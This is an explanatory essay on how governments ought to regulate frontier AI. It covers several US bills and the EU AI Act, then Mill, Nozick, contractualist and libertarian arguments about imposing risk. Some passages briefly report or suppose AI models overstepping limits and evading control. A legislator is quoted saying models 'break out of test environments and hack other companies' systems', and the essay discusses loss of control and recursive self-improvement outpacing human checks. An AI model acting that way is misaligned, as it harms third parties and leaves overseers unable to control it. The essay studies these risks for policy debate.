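# How governments ought to regulate powerful AI models: questions in political philosophy

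## What AI limits are and why they need a moral justification

Governments regulate artificial intelligence for many purposes, including privacy, fair hiring and the protection of children. Newer laws and proposals apply to the most capable models, regardless of how people use them. Some require the companies that build these models to publish safety plans. Others would forbid releasing a model until an official approves it, or ban certain models altogether. An AI limit is any rule backed by state force that restricts building, releasing or using an AI model. Political philosophy, the study of what states may and should do, bears on every AI limit because states enforce each one by threatening people with fines, prison or the closure of their businesses, and many of those people have harmed nobody.

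### Frontier models and their dangers

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize contracts and answer medical questions, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. The developer, the company or body that trains the model, runs enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and corrects them until the model performs well. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies attempt it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the current number at roughly five; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among them.

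A statute that covers "the most capable models at a given time" needs a way to identify them, so legislators look for a numerical threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, which covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have heavier duties, and those that have spent at least $10 billion would have the heaviest. Such thresholds measure expense better than danger. The July version would let the regulator raise them, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so a developer who reached a dangerous capability cheaply could escape the law.

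Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. Meta did this with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. Publication lets outside researchers study a model closely and lets small firms build on it without a large firm's permission. But users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Publication is also irreversible, because ordering the developer to withdraw the model achieves little once there are copies on thousands of private machines. Any limit on releasing an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before the release.

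Catastrophic risk is a chance of very large loss of life or damage. The July version of FRONTIER sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which a model materially contributes. It lists several routes to such an incident, each involving either catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In catastrophic misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with the model's help, for instance with a biological weapon. In loss of control, the model acts against its developer's intentions, and harm can follow even if every user means well. Screening customers may reduce misuse, but it doesn't address a model that escapes control inside the company before any customer has used it, so some proposals also cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

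Small differences in wording determine which dangers a law covers. California's and New York's laws require that the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk arise from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft left out this condition. The July version of FRONTIER includes it. Under that definition, a model that helped a hundred murderers kill one person each in separate incidents would not count as posing a catastrophic risk.

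### What models can do, what the law says and what the state should do

Debates about AI limits mix empirical, legal and normative questions. Testers find out by experiment what a model can do, and statutes and courts settle what the law now demands. Whether the state may restrict the model, and whether it should, are normative questions about what is right, which neither test results nor statutes can answer alone. These two questions also differ from each other, since a state might have the right to license AI and still be foolish to do it.

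Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, touched on all of these when presenting another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, quotes her as saying that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", that the companies "write their own rules", and that "No industry gets to police itself".

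Suppose two legislators agree that AI models have broken into outside systems and that no federal statute requires anyone to check a model before its release. One concludes that developers should have to show that a model is safe before selling it, as aircraft makers must. The other would punish the break-ins and make the developer pay for the damage, but thinks a company with a clean record should not have to prove anything to officials. They could read the same test reports and still disagree, because their dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof and whether exposing strangers to danger is itself wrong. Evidence still matters, since the second legislator might accept the requirement if testers put the chance of disaster at one in ten rather than one in a million, but deciding what chance is high enough to justify it is also a moral judgment.

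Legislators sometimes express a judgment of this kind in technical language. Under the July version of FRONTIER, outside assessors check whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and the bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a moral standard, since it allows a developer to risk strangers' lives whenever the total gain is large enough, even if those strangers gain nothing. The standard may be right, but an assessor cannot establish that by measuring the model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, raises a similar difficulty. One of its purposes, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". Congress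 can use tests to estimate how likely an outcome is, but must still decide how much danger the public should have to accept.

### The range of measures

AI limits differ greatly in how much force they use. From least to most forceful, they include disclosure, outside audit, liability, licensing, limits on the pace of development, prohibition and public takeover.

Disclosure rules require a developer to report or publish what it knows. The developer gives up only some secrecy and may still build and release what it likes. But under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that fails to publish its safety plan or report a serious incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

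An external audit goes further, because it lets someone outside the company read its records and check its claims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who cannot stop a release has limited power. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a proposed framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How much such a rule constrains developers depends on how many testers the government hires.

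Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, leaves developers to decide whether to release a model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability's place in the order is debatable, since fear of a ruinous lawsuit may restrain a company more than a lenient license would.

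Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it, so the default changes from permission to prohibition. A 2023 proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose AI models to register with an independent body and maintain testing, risk management and incident reporting as conditions of a license. OpenAI openly favored licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before Washington turned against regulation that might slow the industry.

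Unlike a license, which covers one model at a time, limits on the pace of development restrict how fast models improve, and they apply even when each new model would pass its tests. They are meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check the results. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to that statement, but the bill would have CAISI track self-improvement, which is much closer to disclosure than to a limit on pace.

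Prohibition removes the option of approval. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill of September 2026, would apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Public takeover goes further still: the state owns or runs the development itself. No major US bill orders this. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does have the Department of Energy study ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that nationalization is among the options. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence.)

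### Three federal bills and one law in force

In December 2026 three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in the United States, and none is law. The table is based on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, who report that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

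| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluation of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The government; in the July version, the Secretary of Commerce by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval |
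| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft) | Compliance with safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce |

FRONTIER relies mainly on disclosure and outside audit, which are near the lower end of the range of measures, but it also includes a much stronger power for emergencies. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The July version also barred states from adding certain duties of their own, but the revised bill dropped that clause.

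MONITOR is a licensing law, and it differs from FRONTIER mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. Under FRONTIER the developer may then release its model, while under MONITOR it may not. The two bills rely on the same kind of tester, but MONITOR places the burden of proof on the developer rather than on officials.

SAFE AI covers more of the range than either. Its evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as letting it ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest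 problem.

The choice of tester also matters morally. Under the July version of FRONTIER, each of the largest developers would hire its own assessor. The bill's drafters saw that this could compromise assessors, so they asked Congress's audit office to report every year on whether assessors remained independent of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing might be faster and more independent, since it would cover only about five developers. But government testing carries a different danger, because the officials examining a company would answer to politicians who could shut down its product.

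The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. In July 2026, an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus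 on AI Enters Into Force."

The European rules require developers to disclose information and test their own models. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can evaluate it, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why these measures need a justification

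A private citizen who demanded a company's records, charged it $1 million for each day's delay and threatened its managers with prison would be committing extortion, but most people think officials can be right to do the same under a statute. The simplest argument that AI limits need a moral justification starts from this difference. Threatening people with force is wrong without a special reason, and every AI limit rests on such threats, so every AI limit needs a special reason.

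Limits on AI need a moral justification even though governments license pilots, drugs and power stations without a philosophical defense. The reason for those limits is often easy to find, whereas people dispute whether the familiar reasons apply to AI. A stronger objection is that the state also uses force when it leaves developers alone, because its police and courts protect their data centers, contracts and trade secrets. If so, letting developers proceed without limits is not a neutral starting point and needs a justification too.

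Seven concerns bear on whether a government has a good enough reason to limit AI. The most widely accepted reason for using force is to prevent harm to others, but a developer who releases a dangerous model may so far have exposed people only to a risk of harm. Precaution concerns how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts, when waiting for proof could mean waiting until the disaster happens. Freedom can count for or against limits, since a license restricts what developers may do, but without one everyone else may be subject to the unchecked power of a few companies. Rights, such as free speech or a claim to safety, may forbid a measure that would do good overall or require one that would not. Punishment raises the question of who deserves a penalty when a model does something nobody intended. Distribution concerns who bears the risks of AI and the burdens of limiting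 it, and who receives the gains. Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce rules, which a body may lack even if the limit it imposes is wise.

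## Harm to others and the wrong of imposing risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the best-known rule about when a society may use force. Under his harm principle, the only purpose for which society may rightfully exercise power over a person "against his will, is to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill applied the rule to public pressure as well as legal penalties, but only for competent adults. He also excluded the peoples he called "barbarians", which few of his admirers now defend. He thought that even harm to others does not always justify force, because interference can do more damage than the harm it stops.

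### What counts as harm to others

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's harm principle in the 1980s, defined harming people as wrongfully setting back their interests. A model that helps a terrorist grow a dangerous virus, or that breaks into a hospital's computers, contributes to harm in this sense. The principle can therefore support rules that require developers to test for such abilities, protect model weights from theft and report serious incidents.

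The harm principle gives much less support to rules that protect adults from themselves. If a man spends every evening with a chatbot and neglects his friends, Mill would let others warn him and argue with him, but not take the chatbot away. Real cases are often less clear. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes lawsuits that seven families filed against frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. The users were the ones injured, but allegedly by another party's product, and a person in a psychosis is not making the kind of free choice that Mill wanted to protect. The harm principle could support requiring developers to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide, but it could hardly support keeping competent adults away from chatbots.

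Offense is an even weaker ground for regulation. A model that writes blasphemous jokes may disgust people without setting back their interests, and Mill would not have let the state forbid it for that reason. Feinberg allowed mild limits on serious offense, such as keeping material out of public view. But a fake sexual image of a real person can harm her by damaging her reputation and working life.

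People also lose out when a competitor does better. Mill observed that whoever wins a post or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and he thought the losers had a claim to protection only against force, fraud and treachery. So the harm principle could support punishing a developer that lied about its model to win customers, but not banning the model to save translators' jobs. This holds even if AI systems eventually outbid people for almost all work and property through lawful trade. Some readers will conclude from this that Mill's principle leaves something out, and it is one reason to treat the distribution of gains and losses separately.

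### Whether a risk is a harm when nothing happens

Most limits on frontier AI aim to prevent disasters that have not occurred. In the meantime, developers are engaged in risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger is unhurt and never learns what happened.

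The gunman seems to have wronged the stranger without harming him, because he had no right to put the stranger's life at risk. Criminal law treats drunk drivers in a similar way, punishing them even when they get home without hitting anyone. Some philosophers think that the gunman did harm the stranger, because people have an interest in being safe as well as in staying alive. But it is hard to name any way in which the stranger's life went worse, since he felt no fear and lost nothing.

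A supporter of the harm principle can approve a law against such gambles without settling this question. Mill's principle allows force for the purpose of preventing harm, and stopping the gunman serves that purpose even if this particular shot would have harmed no one. Mill wrote that an act leaves the sphere of liberty when it carries "a definite risk of damage" to a person or the public. A rule that allowed force only against acts certain to cause harm would permit almost everything. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's remark that no conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire.

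Fried's point is also a problem for the other side, because driving to work and keeping a dog put other people at some risk too. If the state could forbid any act that carries a risk to others, it could forbid nearly any act. Mill suggests a limit on which risks count with the word "definite", but he doesn't specify where it lies.

### Nozick on forbidding, permitting and paying

The American philosopher Robert Nozick looked for that limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that individuals have strong natural rights, and he called an act that intrudes on them a "boundary crossing". He asked why a society should not forbid every boundary crossing the victim has not agreed to, and why it should not permit them all as long as the person responsible pays for the damage.

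Forbidding every act that crosses another person's boundaries would be absurd, because people cross boundaries by accident. If the state punished every accident, even careful people would have to fear punishment whenever they acted. Many useful activities also endanger people whom nobody can identify in advance, so nobody can ask their permission. Nozick pointed out that a railway may endanger a passerby as much as a forced game of Russian roulette played with a gun that has enough chambers. Societies permit the railway and forbid the game because they value railways more. This reason is awkward for believers in natural rights, who think that a person's rights should not depend on how much other people gain by violating them.

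Nozick considered the view that an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm to that person (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed value. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold can be no higher than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one penny, and anyone who exposed you to it would violate your rights. Nozick found no principled way for that tradition to set the threshold elsewhere.

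Allowing any act as long as its victims are compensated afterwards fails for other reasons. One is that it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $10 million to do something to you, and you would accept $1 million. If the company had to ask first, you could bargain for any sum between the two. If it may act first and then restore you to your former level of well-being, it pays $1 million and keeps the other $9 million of benefit. Also, some injuries, above all death, cannot be compensated, and the person who caused an injury may not have the money.

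The reason that interested Nozick most was fear. Someone who hears that a neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbor lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month jumping at noises. If people were free to break arms as long as they paid the victims, many others would live in this fear without ever being attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people would dread even if they were sure of payment. He contrasted these acts with taking someone's car temporarily, which few people would dread if they were sure of payment.

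A government that relied entirely on lawsuits after an AI disaster would permit the risk and require compensation afterwards. Nozick's objections to that arrangement all apply to mass death: the developer would keep the gains, the dead could not collect, no company could pay, and many people would be afraid in the meantime. He raised these objections even though he wanted a state that does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud.

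Nozick also worried about the people a prohibition restricts. An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, yet a law against epileptics driving makes that person's life much harder in a society built around cars. Nozick proposed a principle of compensation, under which people who gain security by forbidding an activity that only might harm others must compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages compared with the normal situation. If the extra security is worth less to those who gain it than the compensation they would owe, they should not impose the prohibition.

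The principle does not entitle everyone who loses money to compensation. Nozick thought that if residents near a factory stop a manufacturer from using an unusually dangerous process, they owe it nothing as long as it has other ways to make a profit. A developer that is barred from releasing one dangerous model but can sell its others is in much the same position. A rule that took everyday AI tools away from blind people who rely on them to read would be closer to the driving ban, so Nozick's principle would require compensating them.

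Much depends on how one describes the activity. The same company may be "running a software business," which many people do, and "training a model that could help kill millions," which few do. Nozick admitted this difficulty and hoped that judging disadvantage would be easier than classifying acts. His principle was also a step in a larger argument for a minimal state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails at every step, but one can still accept the principle as a rule of fairness for states that already exist.

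### Comparing people's claims before and after the outcome

Contractualism assesses risk without setting a probability threshold. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and small objections from many people do not add up to a large one. Rüger illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. The cost-benefit test in the July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, adds up costs and benefits across people.

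Contractualists disagree about when to compare the complaints. The philosopher Johann Frick compares them before anyone knows the outcome, and Rüger describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is sure to save them all but will paralyze one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so about 1,000 children will die. If we instead compare complaints based on the outcome, a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, so we should choose the paralyzing vaccine.

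Frick reaches the opposite answer by considering a single child's prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the paralyzing vaccine gives the child 8 for certain, while the riskier one has an expected value of 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Anyone who cared only about this child would choose the riskier vaccine, and the same reasoning holds for each of the million children. Whatever happens, we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew. Frick would not allow a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names we knew in advance, because we could not tell their families the same thing.

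On Frick's view, a developer could release a model that had a small chance of killing everyone if the release improved each person's own prospects. This condition is demanding because a patient with a fatal disease might gain on balance from faster medical research, while a healthy farmer without internet access would face the same chance of death and gain much less. The contractualist must then compare the farmer's complaint against release with the patient's complaint against delay, without counting how many people are on each side.

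Looking at outcomes gives less guidance about extinction than one might expect. The riskier vaccine will almost certainly kill some child, whereas a model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would probably kill nobody. A contractualist who rejects the vaccine because somebody will almost surely have a grave complaint therefore needs another reason to reject the model. Yet each person faces the same danger in both cases, and the worst outcome is far worse with the model.

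Rüger's objection to Frick uses a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of thick glass, disfiguring the people inside. Disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5 on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her life. When the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected level is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's method favors letting one person die. Rüger finds it incredible that making the boxes opaque could make this right.

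Both ways of comparing complaints face objections. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma: if actual outcomes count, most public policies that create risks become hard to justify, and if only expected outcomes count, contractualism starts to resemble the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that Frick's approach cannot explain why society should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices, since everyone's prospects were acceptable beforehand. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This seems closer to how people think about dangerous technology, though it leaves open how to weigh the two.

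### The argument that developers need consent

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to open for a ship. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family refuses. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has put eight billion lives at risk and, unlike the driver, has asked almost none of the people affected. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers make a similar charge against anyone who develops superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

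The argument can be set out in numbered steps:

1. By building or releasing certain frontier models, a developer exposes nearly everyone to a chance of death.
2. Exposing people to a chance of death without their consent wrongs them.
3. The benefits people may receive from the models do not take the place of consent.
4. People have not consented.
5. The developer is responsible for the risk even if the disaster would come through someone else's misuse of a model.
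6. Therefore, the developer wrongs nearly everyone by building or releasing these models, and may not do so.

The first premise is factual. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and cites a 2023 estimate of 10 to 25% by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Other estimates are far lower. How a government should act on such uncertain evidence is a separate question.

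**Everyday risks.** Premise 2 is false as it stands, because airlines may fly over people without asking them, even though each flight exposes those below to a small chance of death. Häggström agrees that tiny risks are acceptable, and would not object to a driving maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. But a risk that is tiny for each person can mean many expected deaths across a large population. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

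Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

The risks from aircraft and AI may differ in more than size. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since each gains the freedom to drive or fly in return for accepting the same risks from others. Nozick replied that a child killed by a car never enjoyed the freedom that was supposed to make the exchange fair. Even so, Fried's idea explains much of our tolerance for traffic. It offers little justification for the risks imposed by frontier developers,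 because a handful of companies create them and the billions of people who bear them impose nothing comparable in return. Premise 2 is more plausible if it condemns only nontrivial risks of death that are not part of a fair exchange.

**Benefits to those exposed.** A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would do her good, and this supports premise 3. But the surgeon can ask her, whereas a developer cannot ask eight billion people. The developer has only a weak claim to be in the position of doctors who treat an unconscious patient because it is in her interest. People differ greatly in what they stand to gain and in how much risk they will take, and many of them, unlike the unconscious patient, are able to refuse. Some would not accept a substantial risk of death for any sum of money. Benefits still matter, because if a model were likely to prevent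 more deaths than it risked, stopping it would leave some people to die who might have lived, and they would have a complaint too.

**Tacit consent.** A developer might reply to premise 4 that people accept the risk of extinction by using its products. But using a chatbot to draft a letter is poor evidence that someone accepts that risk, especially if they have never heard of it. Tacit consent also requires a reasonable way to refuse, and avoiding AI does not provide one, because people who never use it would die in the same disaster.

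Explicit consent from everyone is also unattainable, which is the more serious problem. Häggström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out. If each person had that right over large engineering projects, anyone could stop them all, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would halt. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central and voters understand it, but in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

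The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had over 133,000 signatories by Rost's count, asks for something similar, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* objects that the statement is naive about geopolitics and the need for technological defense. This objection concerns the ban's likely effects and does not show that developers have anyone's consent.

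If a vote replaces individual consent, a majority can authorize a risk that the minority refuses, so the minority still faces danger without having agreed to it. American voters also cannot consent for people in Kenya, who would be exposed to the same model. The argument then becomes one for a duty to obtain authorization from a body with the right to give it, and much of the dispute shifts to which body that is.

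**Misuse by someone else.** Ordinarily, a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing. A defender of Premise 5 needs a reason to treat developers differently. Mill discussed a closer case, the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses as well as murderous ones. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate purposes. But he would have let the state require sellers to label poisons and record each buyer's name and stated purpose. By analogy, he might have supported requiring developers to screen customers and keep records before he supported licensing.

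The analogy weakens as the possible harm grows. A poison seller's register helps the police catch someone who has killed a few people, but it is of little use after an engineered pandemic. Control also matters, since the developer of an open-weight model can foresee that it won't be able to cut off a dangerous user after release. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares developers of AI agents with chemical manufacturers and argues for holding them responsible when they lack proper safeguards, although it concedes that researchers are already working on such safeguards. Premise 5 is therefore plausible where misuse is foreseeable, the harm could be vast and the developer could have reduced the danger. It isn't needed if the model itself escapes control, because no other wrongdoer then comes between the developer and the harm.

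### Paying before the disaster

If developers cannot obtain everyone's consent, perhaps they could pay for the risk instead. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res 2023) argues that even someone who wants very little government should demand this. He begins with a neighbor's factory that fills the air with lead dust. A believer in free markets can insist that the factory pay for the damage without giving up any principle. But some people cause more damage than they can pay for, and then the victims bear the loss.

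For ordinary risks, liability insurance solves the problem that people can cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will do so, and the group can cover the cost if each member pays in a tenth of their wealth. A person who takes the same risk without insurance keeps any gains but leaves others to bear the loss if the damage occurs. Soares regards this as probabilistic theft.

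The comparison isn't exact, because a thief certainly takes something, while the public may lose nothing. But the developer still gains something valuable, the freedom to impose a risk on other people, and would have to pay for it in a fair market. Some industries already enforce this principle. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that nearly all the world's major oil shipping facilities turn away tankers without liability cover, and that Iran's oil exports fell sharply when its cargoes could not get it.

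Ordinary insurance is useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. An insurer could sell the cover cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay. Soares concludes that the money must go to the people at risk before the disaster, as the price of exposing them to it. Nozick had similarly suggested that if nobody can compensate the dead, the next best arrangement may be to compensate everyone exposed to a fatal risk. By contrast, the catastrophe bonds proposed in AI Frontiers for extreme AI risks could help only after disasters that leave survivors and working markets.

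A reader who replied to Soares worked out what such payments might cost. The calculation assumes a 0.38% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100 and values the world at 20 years of its economic output, or $2,000 trillion based on 2023 output of roughly $100 trillion. The expected loss is then $7.6 trillion, or about $99 billion a year over 77 years. The 0.38% is an old estimate by forecasters with good track records, used here only to show the method. At 10%, the same method gives about $2.6 trillion a year.

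The valuation affects the result as much as the probability does. The $99 billion comes to only about $12 a year for each of eight billion people, because the method values each life at $250,000. If we value a life at $10 million, which is closer to the figures US regulators use, the bill rises to almost $4 trillion a year. Even an activity with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world, a risk that nobody would normally notice, would cost about $1 million a year.

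Other readers pointed to deeper problems. A state would have to choose the probability of extinction itself, because no record of past extinctions exists from which to calculate it, and it could abuse that power. A developer might also offer to pay its premium with wealth it has not yet created. If it planned to keep 10% of the wealth created by superintelligence, it could promise to keep only 9% and call the difference its premium, without making anyone safer. But if the state refused such promises, a project with a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of making everyone better off might be unable to afford the premium.

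Payment also does not guarantee agreement. Soares describes the payment as a trade that leaves both sides better off, but a trade requires each party to accept the price. If everyone may refuse, every individual again has a veto. If a public body sets the price and people must accept it, the scheme is a tax with a dividend, and it is open to Nozick's objection that forced compensation lets one side keep most of the gains. Soares offered the idea to show what is wrong with uncovered risk, and did not think the world could run such a scheme. He advocates a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states.

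### Direct threats and preventive self-defense

Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted to abolish the state, would have rejected both the payments and the halt. In *The Ethics of Liberty* he argued that force is a proper response only to a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shows itself in an overt act. Once vague and future threats count, he warned, "all manner of tyranny becomes excusable". (Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* reprints the same book's attack on Nozick.) By Rothbard's test, nobody may stop a company from training a model in its own data center, because the company has not attacked anyone and the harm that critics fear lies in the future and might take many forms.

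Other libertarians draw the line differently. The US Libertarian Party's 2016 platform would have allowed criminal laws against "deliberate actions that place others involuntarily at significant risk of harm". The argument for a broader rule starts from ordinary self-defense. You may grab a man's arm before his punch lands. If your neighbor Bob stacks dynamite on his own land, right beside your bedroom wall, you don't have to wait for him to light the fuse, even if he insists that he only likes how it looks. Malice doesn't seem necessary either. Bob might be building a homemade nuclear reactor for research and sincerely trust his own skill. You may still have it stopped if a reasonable person would conclude that it is very likely to hurt you badly.

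This reply shows that Rothbard's test is too narrow, since the threat from the reactor might become immediate only when it was too late to act. It does not follow that anyone may attack a developer. Someone who fears the reactor should take the evidence to a court or another impartial body, partly because the fear may be mistaken. The examples also assume that harm is very likely, but many people who worry about AI put the chance of disaster well below half. Extending the reply to AI requires accepting that a smaller chance is enough when the possible loss is large enough, which is the kind of reasoning Rothbard feared. Engineers also broadly agree about what makes a reactor dangerous but agree much less about AI, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same developer poses a threat to defend against.

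## How much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts

Tests may not show how dangerous a frontier model is before its developer wants to release it, but a government that acts on suspicion alone may stop useful work without preventing any harm. Much of the philosophical writing on this problem comes from environmental policy, where regulators have long had to make decisions about chemicals and emissions before scientists understood their effects.

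### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under scientific uncertainty. According to its weak form, uncertainty about whether an activity causes serious harm is not a good reason to put off precautions. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Few people reject the weak form, since scientists are hardly ever fully certain, but it gives little guidance. It implies that doubts about whether humans could lose control of AI are not by themselves a good reason to reject a licensing bill, but it doesn't settle whether a government should pass one.

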